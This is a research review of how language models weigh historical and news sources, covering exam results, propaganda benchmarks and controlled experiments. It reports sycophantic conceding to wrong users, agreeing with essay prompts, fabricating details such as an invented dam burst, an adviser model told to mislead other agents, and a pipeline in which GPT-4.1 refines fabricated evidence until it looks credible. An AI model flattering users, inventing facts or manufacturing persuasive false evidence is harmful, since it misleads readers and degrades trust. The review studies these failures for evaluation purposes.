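The few failures are more useful to a test-maker than the averages. Of 2,688 short answers, 215 scored zero, and the researchers found two patterns among them. In the first, the model named the right people and ideas but put events in the wrong period or order. In the second, which the researchers call "source decontextualization", the model treated a source as a set of facts about the world rather than as a document that somebody wrote at a particular time. In the grain-store case, a model making the second mistake would read the government's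 communiqué and report that smugglers had burned the store.

That diagnosis would matter a great deal for a test with dishonest sources, but the paper's main example doesn't support it well. Candidates must say which of two chronicle fragments describes later events, and justify their answer from the information in both. Six of the eight models failed on every attempt. The researchers fault them for comparing the content of the fragments instead of considering the author's context. But the task requires comparing the content, since it is about the order of the events, not when they were written down. The models' fault was that they made this comparison badly.

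A question from 2025 is better evidence. It quotes three documents and asks which is the oldest. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right once in three attempts, and the other four models were never right. Those four included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score on the whole exam. The models that failed recognised the documents but couldn't put them in order. Dating a document is one of the first steps in source criticism, and an overall score of 96.6% didn't reveal this failure. Models also earned only 46% of the available marks on a 2023 question about whether two sources came from the same communist-era propaganda campaign. Two questions are too few to show how often models make such mistakes.

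The essays reveal a problem with the marking. Some topics gave a statement that candidates were supposed to reject or accept only in part, such as that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 simply agreed with the statement in two-thirds of these essays. Newer models were not generally better at disagreeing:

| Company | Older model: rejected the statement | Newer model: rejected the statement |
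|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 78% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 33% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Google | 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 67% (GPT-4o) | 11% (GPT-5.4) |
| xAI | 22% (Grok 4) | 56% (Grok 4.20) |

These percentages come from only a handful of essays per model, so the differences between companies may be due to chance. Essays that argued the wrong side got almost the same marks as those that argued the right side, averaging 14.68 out of 15 compared with 14.69.

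The paper concludes that the essays reward fluent writing more than historical thinking. The marking is partly defensible, because what contributed most to a country's decline is a question of interpretation, and a teacher might reasonably give full marks to a good argument on either side. But a dossier test has to score the verdict separately from the writing, because under the same marking scheme an elegant answer that wrongly blamed the smugglers would lose only a hundredth of a point.

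The habit of agreeing also affects how examiners should word a question. In half the runs, they could ask how probable it is that soldiers alone set the fire, and in the other half, how probable it is that smugglers alone did. A model that answers 0.7 both times is agreeing with the question, since the evidence is the same in every run and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

### Why history benchmarks disagree

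Hutchinson compared five history benchmarks because their results conflicted. Models appeared to have expert-level knowledge on some and failed dramatically on others. Hauser and colleagues note that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, but only 46.0% on their own benchmark, HiST-LLM. Both tests offer four answers per question, so the multiple-choice format can't explain the gap. School questions cover famous events that many websites describe, and school history leans towards the West. HiST-LLM's questions cover particular institutions in societies that few people have written about.

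Hutchinson argues that models are good at recognising patterns but poor at historical reasoning, so their scores collapse when a test uses unfamiliar material and open-ended answers. The Polish exam results only partly fit this explanation. The exam asks for open-ended answers, and much of it concerns Polish history, but the best models scored above 96%. They may have been exposed to the papers and official answers online. Several are also newer than Hutchinson's comparison, submitted in November 2025, so his conclusion that historical reasoning is beyond frontier models applies to an earlier generation.

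How well a model appears to do also depends on which people it is compared with. A model looks brilliant beside eighteen-year-olds who average 44%. Gao and colleagues found that leading models beat historians who worked from memory but fell far short of historians who could consult books. A dossier test resembles the open-book condition, so its human baseline should be people who have read the same dossier.

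### Whether models repeat official falsehoods

None of these exams is designed to measure whether a model believes a liar. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a false one that a government or political movement has promoted. One event is the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which spread radiation across the Urals. Soviet officials said nothing about it or called it a small industrial accident.

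The researchers put each event into 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a fact check, a museum label, a speech and a social media post. Each of the 5,500 prompts has a neutral version and a version that pushes for the false account, for example by asking the model to defend the country against false accusations. Three language models acted as judges and compared every response with both the factual and the false account. A response counted as non-factual unless at least two judges placed it closer to the factual account.

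With neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of responses were non-factual, depending on the model. When the prompt requested the false account, 80.7% to 96.9% were non-factual. All figures in this table are percentages of non-factual responses.

| Model | Neutral prompt, majority of judges | False account requested, majority | Requested, judged by GPT-5-nano | Requested, judged by Qwen3 | Requested, judged by Gemma 3 |
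|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.3 |

Under neutral prompts, the models seldom endorsed the whole lie, doing so in only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's non-factual responses. Far more often, they mentioned the event but left out or softened the worst of it, for example by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". This is a serious fault in an answer about a massacre, and a test that scores only a verdict might miss it. Short or ceremonial formats, such as social posts and commemorative speeches, produced the most non-factual responses, and fact checks were among the formats that produced the fewest. A model that can give an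 accurate account may therefore still omit it in some formats, such as a museum label.

Some non-factual responses had nothing to do with propaganda. When one prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym, the model invented a dam that burst and swept away villages. No government had told that story, so the error was a failure of memory or honesty.

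The figures of 80.7% to 96.9% are alarming for anyone worried about mass-produced propaganda. They are much weaker evidence about judgement, because a model can write a nationalist's speech on request without believing it, just as a barrister can defend a client without believing them. The researchers could have tested what the models believed by following each speech with a neutral question about what happened.

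The judges' ratings differed more than the majority figures suggest. For GPT-4.1-mini under neutral prompts, Qwen3 classified 8.3% of responses as non-factual and Gemma 3 classified 28.2%. Ortu and colleagues write that the choice of judge affected the absolute scores but not the comparisons between models. That is roughly true for the neutral prompts, but when the prompt requested the false account, Gemma 3 rated Qwen3-32B the most resistant model and Grok-3-mini the least, while the other two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini above the other three models. An examiner who used only Gemma 3 would therefore have recommended different models from one who used either of the other judges, and at least one of them would have been wrong.

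Five graduate students in language technology checked 30 of the responses, and the judges' majority verdict matched the students' majority verdict 86.2% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that no professional historian helped to choose the events, write the accounts or mark the answers. A historian might have noticed that one entry dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960 in its title and to 1968 in its factual account. Guinea accounts for 50 of the 500 events and had a non-factual rate of 38.4%, compared with 11.4% for Germany. The researchers suggest that models were trained on fewer good English sources about such countries. The same shortage could have made the dataset's accounts less reliable.

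The instructions also require judges to penalise a response for understating a death toll, but not for giving a higher figure than the factual account, as long as the response reflects how severe the event was. This makes sense for catching denial, but on Katyn it could excuse a model for repeating Germany's inflated count of the bodies. A model that exaggerated every atrocity would do well under these instructions, even though it would do badly on any test of calibration.

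The five models were small or medium-sized even by 2025 standards, so the rates can't be used to estimate how leading models would perform today. The rates also measure only one part of source criticism, resistance to a motivated falsehood, and the models had to resist it from memory, without seeing a document.

### Propaganda about current events

Two tests from 2026 used larger models. The government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language built one of them with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks Russian influence campaigns. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that this test put 75 questions to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. The questions cover 14 propaganda narratives. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the topics include the status of Crimea, the history of NATO and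 the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states during the Second World War. Some questions are neutral, some contain a false assumption, and some are meant to elicit misinformation.

A Claude model marked each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Claude Fable 5 came top with an overall score of 95.2 and other Claude models came just below it, while the French company Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. Propastop's experts validated the marking, which makes gross favouritism unlikely, but a model judge may still give higher marks to answers written in its own style. Marking the same answers with another company's model would be a simple check for this bias. The Institute of the Estonian Language openly publishes the data from its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which includes the benchmark.

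The models in the Estonian test had no access to the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 experiment with six popular chatbots that did have access. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put the 30 questions to the chatbots.

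On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

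This experiment tests source criticism more fully than the others, because the chatbots had to find sources and some of them assessed what they found. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and accounts linked to it, not from an audit. Historians also start by asking where a claim comes from. In another case, Meta AI got the origin wrong. It attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a forged video that imitated the magazine.

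Meta AI did mention, six paragraphs down, that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR coded a response as a debunk only if it was right at the start, sound in its analysis and right in its conclusion, and treated mixed responses as failures. Google objected that many of the responses counted as failures gave readers useful context and links. NPR's rule is sensible for a reader in a hurry, but it discards information that matters to an examiner, since an answer that repeats a story with a warning is better than one that repeats it without. Asking each chatbot for a probability would have separated these two kinds of answer.

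NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have failed on stories that had few good sources. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. An experimenter would have to keep the topic fixed and change only the sources to tell the two explanations apart.

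### Remembering both sides and keeping to one answer

To weigh a dispute from memory, a model has to recall both sides of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the dataset that includes the two death tolls for the 1918 influenza, asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which published sources conflict, without showing them any documents. Kimi K3, the best of them, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed completely on 2.4%.

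The researchers counted how many pages in a web collection supported each account. The more pages supported the less common account, the more often models recalled both. Most of the questions are about small matters such as dates and ages, but the pattern is worrying for disputes in which one side controlled the newspapers. A model that relies on memory will tend to give the account that more people wrote down. Combining models had limited benefit, because on 206 questions none of the 32 models gave both accounts. A dossier avoids the problem by giving the model both accounts, but the model then has to decide between them, which this benchmark doesn't test.

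A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate the statement from 1 to 10, then write an essay. They gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four identical runs in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Some models answered yes and then gave a low rating, or switched positions when asked in another language.

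Inconsistent answers across repeated runs are weaker evidence of confusion than they seem. The instructions forbade "it depends", so an uncertain model had to pick a side. A model that leaned 93% towards yes, and answered yes at that rate, would give the same answer in all four runs only about 75% of the time. Several of the statements are also matters of opinion, such as whether the 1920 Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to the Hungarians.

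It is harder to excuse a model whose answers change between languages. One test statement was that Romanians were the majority in Transylvania in 1918, a factual claim that Hungarian and Romanian nationalists have had reason to care about. Answers in Hungarian agreed with the overall consensus only 38% of the time. Agreement was nearly perfect in every language on whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. A related study in *Nature*, mentioned by NPR, found that models spoke more favourably of China's government when asked in Chinese. Translating a dossier is therefore a useful flip test.

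### Known falsehoods and open disputes

The propaganda tests are weak evidence that models can judge dishonest sources, because somebody had already established that each story was false. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every narrative in the NPR experiment, and a chatbot with web access might have found one. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Models would not have this help in an open dispute, where nobody has written a fact-check yet.

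The choice of claims also rewards a model for distrusting everything a source says. All 15 of NPR's stories were false, so a program that rejected every claim from Moscow, Beijing or Tehran would have scored 100%. If the researchers had added 15 true claims from the same governments, it would have scored 50%. Estonia's benchmark has the same weakness, since it starts from narratives that serve Russia. If an Allied government had drawn up a list of Nazi propaganda narratives in 1943, it might well have included the claim that the Soviets had shot the Polish officers at Katyn. That claim was true, so a model that gave the right answer would have lost marks.

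The two tasks even call for opposite answers. Ortu and colleagues' judges fail a response for "false balance" if it treats the factual and false accounts as equally valid, which is right when one is a proven lie. *Blind Men and the Elephant* rewards a model for giving both accounts. That works for the influenza toll, but one item in its published data lists both Honolulu and Mombasa as reported birthplaces of Barack Obama. A model that answers only "Honolulu" gets credit for a partial answer, while one that presents both cities as equally likely would satisfy this benchmark but fail under Ortu and colleagues' rules.

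A model can therefore do well on propaganda tests and still judge disputes very badly. Good results do rule out one kind of failure, which is repeating notorious lies without being asked. A model that does this is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar lies.

A propaganda test could become a test of judgement with little new material. For the Ukrainian monastery, examiners could collect only what each side had published by the morning after the shelling, along with any photographs and witness statements available by then. They would ask for a probability and score it against what investigators eventually established.

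### Historians' own trials

Some historians have tested models on sources they know well and published the results. Lorna Waddington reported contradictory answers about Joseph Goebbels's diary, and Jordan Sand described a trial with a wartime schoolgirl's diary. Both diaries need careful reading, because a propaganda minister may write for posterity even in private, and a schoolgirl may write what she thinks an adult wants to read.

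Other historians have been more impressed. Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians*, written when OpenAI's o1 was fairly new, expresses growing optimism about AI as a tool for historical research. Humphries's success with the 1808 sketchbook also supports that optimism.

An expert who knows a document well can spot a subtle misreading that a model judge would miss, and can ask follow-up questions that no benchmark contains. But people write about trials that surprised them, so their articles don't show how often a model fails. If a model contradicts itself in one conversation out of ten and a thousand historians try it, about a hundred will see a failure and nine hundred a success, and the published articles could come from either group. Each article also describes one version of a product, which the company may replace within months, and another historian who asks the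 same question may get a different answer.

Such reports are most useful as ideas for test items. After a report of a contradiction about a diary, for example, an examiner could ask the same question in twenty separate conversations and count how often the answer changes. The examiner would record the model's version and the exact wording, and have an expert check each answer against the diary. Halfway through a conversation, the examiner could also tell the model that its last answer was wrong when it was right. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online literacy whom NPR interviewed, gets better answers by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time. But if a model drops a correct answer as readily as it corrects a mistake, a historian who already knows the diary will be able to correct it, while a reader who doesn't may talk it out of a correct answer.

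## Controlled experiments on how models weigh sources

When a model sides with a liar, an exam or a propaganda test rarely shows why. The model may have missed that the source was poor, or it may have noticed but given this no weight. Experimenters can tell these failures apart with invented cases, because they can change only one thing about a source and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping two track records

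*What Counts as Evidence?*, published in October 2026, tests how 13 models weigh sources in 500 invented scenarios. In one, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00, and two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In eight earlier cases that somebody checked, one observer was right seven times and the other four times. The model has to say which observer has the better track record and which cabinet the evidence supports, answering each question in a separate conversation so that one reply can't influence the other. The researchers then swap the track records, leave the reports unchanged, and ask again.

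The scores measure how much more often, in percentage points, a model picks a cabinet once its observer has the better record. A model that always follows the better observer scores 100, and a model whose choices never change scores 0. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last two columns come from tests of independence.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence, equal records (points) | Effect of independence, two messages (points) |
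|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

All six models identified the better observer almost every time, but they differed widely in whether they used that information. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice after the swap, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Both would have scored nearly full marks on a test that only asked them to assess the sources.

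The researchers don't treat either choice of cabinet as correct, but Bayes' rule suggests one. An observer who is right four times out of eight is no better than a coin toss, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. A record of seven out of eight, taken at face value, gives a ratio of 7. The model should therefore follow the better observer, as GPT-6 Sol did, unless it has a strong reason to expect the binder in one cabinet. Never switching would make sense only if, before reading the reports, the model thought one cabinet was more than seven times as likely as the other, perhaps because the binder was there at 10:00 and binders seldom move.

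The forced choice hides smaller changes. A model that lowered its probability for the upper cabinet from 90% to 60% would pick that cabinet both times and score 0, so some low scorers may have given the track record some weight. Asking models for a probability would show these changes.

Qwen3.8-27B was also worse at reading the records than the 99.5% figure suggests. When the two observers had equal records and "equal" was one of the options, it answered correctly no more than 3% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol.

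### Copies and reminders

In another part of the test, the researchers give both observers the same track record, good or poor, and vary whether the later reports rest on two separate observations or only one. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. Testing only track records would rank GPT-6 Sol far above GPT-5.4, and testing only independence would rank it far below.

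Despite the figure of 0.7, GPT-6 Sol probably does use the sources' independence when their track records don't already determine its choice. In the same part of the test, giving both observers good records instead of poor ones changed its choices by 94.3 points, which left at most 5.7 points for independence. In a separate comparison, the model always receives two messages, and the researchers change only whether both relay the same observation. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

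GPT-5.4 came close to what source criticism recommends. Repeating one message changed its choices by only 2.7 points, and having a second messenger relay the same observation changed them by 1.3. A second, independent observation changed them by 75. However, each message in these scenarios names the observation it came from. The grain-store dossier doesn't state that the foreign newspaper copied the communiqué, so the model has to infer this from the similar wording.

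The researchers also tested whether they could get models to use what they had noticed. They gave three Qwen models the same scenarios with various additions just before the question:

- irrelevant text of similar length, as a control;
- a paragraph restating the relevant facts about each source;
- the same facts arranged as a ledger;
- the ledger plus a rule, which told the model to consider track records, the quality of the evidence, independence and timing.

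Restating the facts raised the effect of swapping track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts as a ledger made little further difference, but adding the rule raised the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points, respectively. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the rule made the model more sensitive to independence. In a related test, a reminder of the exact track records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B.

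These results mean that a dossier's instructions can change a score as much as the choice of model does. A model that weighs track records only when told to shows it can follow advice, which is useful but isn't the same as judgement. Examiners could run each dossier with and without that instruction and report both scores.

Tests should also shuffle the order of the sources. Changing only which paragraph came first shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 42 points, though even irrelevant text reduced that effect to 16 points. The order hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's choices.

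Real archives rarely contain a track record as clear as seven out of eight. More importantly, nobody in these scenarios has a reason to lie. The observers make mistakes, and the messengers accurately repeat what they were told.

### Speakers with something to gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount speakers who profit from being believed. They took their ideal response from a mathematical model in psychology. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to say by combining the listener's reward and his own:

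combined reward = *λ* × listener's reward + (1 − *λ*) × speaker's reward

The weight *λ* runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a flat is worth either +10 or −10 to a buyer, and the person recommending it earns 10 if she buys. A friend with a *λ* of 0.8 gets a combined reward of 10 if the flat is good and −6 if it is bad, so he will recommend only a good one. A stranger with a *λ* of 0.1 gets 10 if it is good and 8 if it is bad, so he will recommend either. An ideal listener works backwards from these rewards, so she learns a lot from the friend's recommendation and almost nothing from the stranger's.

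In the main experiment, 16 speakers recommended something in finance, property or medicine. They differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The researchers measured the correlation between each speaker's influence on a language model and the ideal influence. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in step and 0 when they are unrelated. Ordinary models had correlations above 0.78 with the ideal and above 0.9 with human answers. Reasoning models had lower correlations with the ideal, from 0.32 to 0.72.

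The researchers then had models judge products from 300 real sponsored segments in YouTube videos. The correlation with the ideal fell below 0.2, partly because the surrounding material distracted the models from the speaker's motives. A prompt that drew attention to those motives improved the match substantially. The comparison with the invented cases is a little unfair to the models, because everyone in the videos was paid to praise a product. Motives therefore varied much less, which tends to lower a correlation even if the reasoning is equally good. But the narrow range of motives wouldn't explain why the prompt helped.

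In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. One player then either received deliberate advice from the other or secretly saw the other's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, moved further towards the answer they had secretly seen than towards the advice. Historians make a similar distinction when they prefer a quartermaster's ledger to a communiqué. However, both kinds of information influenced the models much more when they reasoned step by step. In three of four conditions, they then moved over 60% of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35% for people.

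A correlation measures whether a model ranks speakers sensibly, so it can be high even if the model believes all of them too much. The invented cases also state the speaker's payment in dollars, whereas a historian has to work out what an author hoped to gain. Since *λ* can't fall below zero, the ideal can't directly represent someone who wants to harm the listener, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) suggests that language models may neglect such motives too. The lieutenant in the grain-store case had a grudge but no money at stake.

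### Advisers and users who push

A model may also have to act on what someone tells it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses;
- choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam;
- picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw.

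Each task had one best outcome, so the ideal response was to follow advice only when it led to that outcome. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which knew the best answer and was told either to help or to mislead.

Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%. Malicious advice lowered success by about 41 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. The models could still distinguish the two. When asked to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of +0.54.

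Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser naively and didn't use their own ability to evaluate the advice. The results with swapped track records fit that conclusion, but averages can't fully establish it. The models might have rejected the advice they rated at −0.9 and followed the advice they mistakenly rated at +0.2. The researchers would need to show how often a model followed a suggestion it had just rated as harmful. The study also has only 24 tasks, four of them on the web.

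Both experiments tested Qwen3.8-27B. The model completely ignored track records, but malicious advice cut its success with the online listings by 60 points. Its failure to use track records therefore wasn't a sign that it generally resists outside influence.

A one-paragraph warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average, and a more elaborate program recovered 36. The program had the model choose an action without seeing the advice, and rate the suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments. It used the ratings to update a trust score for the adviser by Bayes' rule, starting from 0.5, and followed whichever choice had more support.

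The details of the program suggest that it worked largely by ignoring the adviser. When the program rates a first suggestion at *v*, on a scale from −1 to 1, its trust in the adviser rises to 0.5 + 0.25*v*² if the rating is positive and falls to 0.5 − 0.25*v*² if it is negative. The program then compares that trust with an estimate of the model's own success rate, which was typically around 0.7. A first piece of advice that contradicted the model's choice would therefore need a rating of about 0.9 to prevail. In the shopping and coding tasks, the model received only one piece of advice. So it isn't surprising that the program reduced success by 17 points when the adviser was honest, compared with 16 points for the short warning.

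To tell whether a model has become more discerning or just more suspicious, researchers need to test it with both honest and dishonest speakers. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way, using questions that each model consistently got right and questions that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user disagreed with the model's answer in the same words in both cases, so the user was wrong about the first set and right about the second.

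The researchers measured how much more readily a model gave in to a user who was right than to one who was wrong, which they called discrimination, separately from its overall readiness to give in. Their ideal is a model that re-examines the question and gives no weight to claims it can't check, such as a stated profession. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not the user was right. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated best and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time.

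Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user named a textbook as authority, without reporting what it contained, than when the user simply disagreed. Irving's footnotes influenced readers in much the same way. Naming a textbook also made four of the models worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could have done better at this. Stronger wording had little effect.

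Basta and colleagues also told models to change an answer only on checkable grounds. When a user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also cut its rate of conceding to right users from 99% to 38%. The instruction therefore raises the share of correct reactions from 51% to about 64% if half of these users are right, but lowers it from 80% to 48% if four in five are right.

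In a second test, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule. They could check one line from the system to see whether the user was verified, which may explain why they did so much better than the agents in Robinson and colleagues' study, where losses were large. Those agents had to choose a website or a listing using their own judgement, against an adviser who knew the right answer and tailored its arguments.

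Historical disputes resemble the second situation but are harder in one respect. The program built by Robinson and colleagues first prompts the model for the choice it would make without the adviser. A historical dispute may offer no basis for such a choice, because everything known about the event may come from people with a stake in it.

### Kinds of source, and repeated text

A dossier also identifies what kind of source the model is reading, which could bias it before it considers the source's motives. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and are now at least a generation old.

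The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, such as two nationalities for the same woman. They measured how likely a model was to choose each fact, first without any sources and then with each fact attributed to an invented source. The difference shows the effect of the source alone. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

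Schuster and colleagues don't present this ranking as correct, and they note that outside interests can capture institutions. Their only firm standard is that repeating a claim shouldn't reverse a model's preference. Preferring the government is often reasonable for the facts in their test, because a civil registry is a good source for a date of birth and has no reason to falsify it. The same preference would be dangerous in the grain-store case, where the government is a suspect. A better test would keep the agency the same and change only the question, from the date of a soldier's birth to whether he had shot a prisoner.

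Repeating a claim could also reverse the ranking, and the repetition mattered far more than the number of people making the claim. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's single statement, after an average change of 30 points. Two different users making the claim in separate tables had about the same effect, at 34 points. When the researchers named both users above one table, so that the claim appeared only once, the change was 6 points and the models still preferred the government's statement.

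GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, barely responded to repetition in *What Counts as Evidence?*. This may be partly because they are newer models. The experiment's design could also explain it, since every message named the observation it was based on, which showed which messages were repeats. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the models could not tell whether the two users had agreed independently or one had copied the other. Testing the older models on messages labelled this way would show how much of the difference is due to the labels.

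Asking models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better, though the researchers tried it on only one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons, so examiners can't replace a test with a questionnaire about sources. The researchers also added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%, even though nothing in the text could settle who was right. A calibrated model should have stayed close to 50% between the two facts unless it had a reason to trust one source more.

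### The reputations of real news sites

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues used 132 real news sites, which have a history that invented sources lack. Each site had a reliability score that combined several existing ratings. They asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. After a model answered, they told it that a particular site had given a different figure and asked what its answer was now. The site's figure was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value. The full experiment had almost 670,000 trials.

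Ideally, a model should change its answer more for a more reliable site, change it more when the new figure is closer to the truth, and keep an answer that was already right. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed with all three rules.

The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When two sites gave the same wrong figure for the same question, a model changed its answer more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability did, though neither had much influence. Newer and larger models were no better at using a site's reputation, but they were better at taking into account whether a figure was true and at keeping correct answers. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, while GPT-3.5 kept 58%.

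The researchers then had models rate each site's reliability before revising their answers. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about the sites' reliability. The size of their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used only part of that information. The same gap appeared with the binders, but this time the sources were real organisations.

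Low sensitivity to reputation wasn't necessarily a mistake in this experiment. A site that publishes false political stories has no obvious reason to lie about Angolan schools in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim, but no claim-specific ratings exist on the necessary scale. They also paired sites with figures at random, so the reputable sites were wrong as often as the others. A model that followed its first rule perfectly wouldn't have given more accurate answers.

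Two differences between the experiments help explain why the type of source had a clear effect on models in *Whose Facts Win?* when a site's reliability had almost none here. Schuster and colleagues gave their models two claims about people who don't exist, distinguished only by their source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' models already had an answer to compare with the new figure. A government registry and an anonymous user also differ much more than two news sites do. The experiments do agree that popularity affects models, which is more worrying because in a country where the government owns the biggest newspaper, a large circulation reflects control of the press and isn't evidence of accuracy.

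A model answering questions about Katyn or the Gulf of Tonkin could draw on both its memory of the event and the reputations of the people in the dossier, and a single score couldn't separate their effects. Fictional names remove the memory but also the reputations.

### Evidence refined until it looks credible

Most of the false claims in these experiments are crude, but real propagandists revise their work. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MisBelief that imitates this process. GPT-4.1 first writes a false claim based on a true news article. In three further roles, it drafts several pieces of supporting evidence, such as expert statements or leaked reports, checks them for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrites them to remove the conflicts. The checking and rewriting repeat for several rounds.

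The researchers produced 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas and at three levels of difficulty. They asked models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Because the claims are all false, the ideal rating is always close to 1. The next table gives the average ratings for the hardest claims, which subtly distort the original article.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After one round | After three rounds |
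|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

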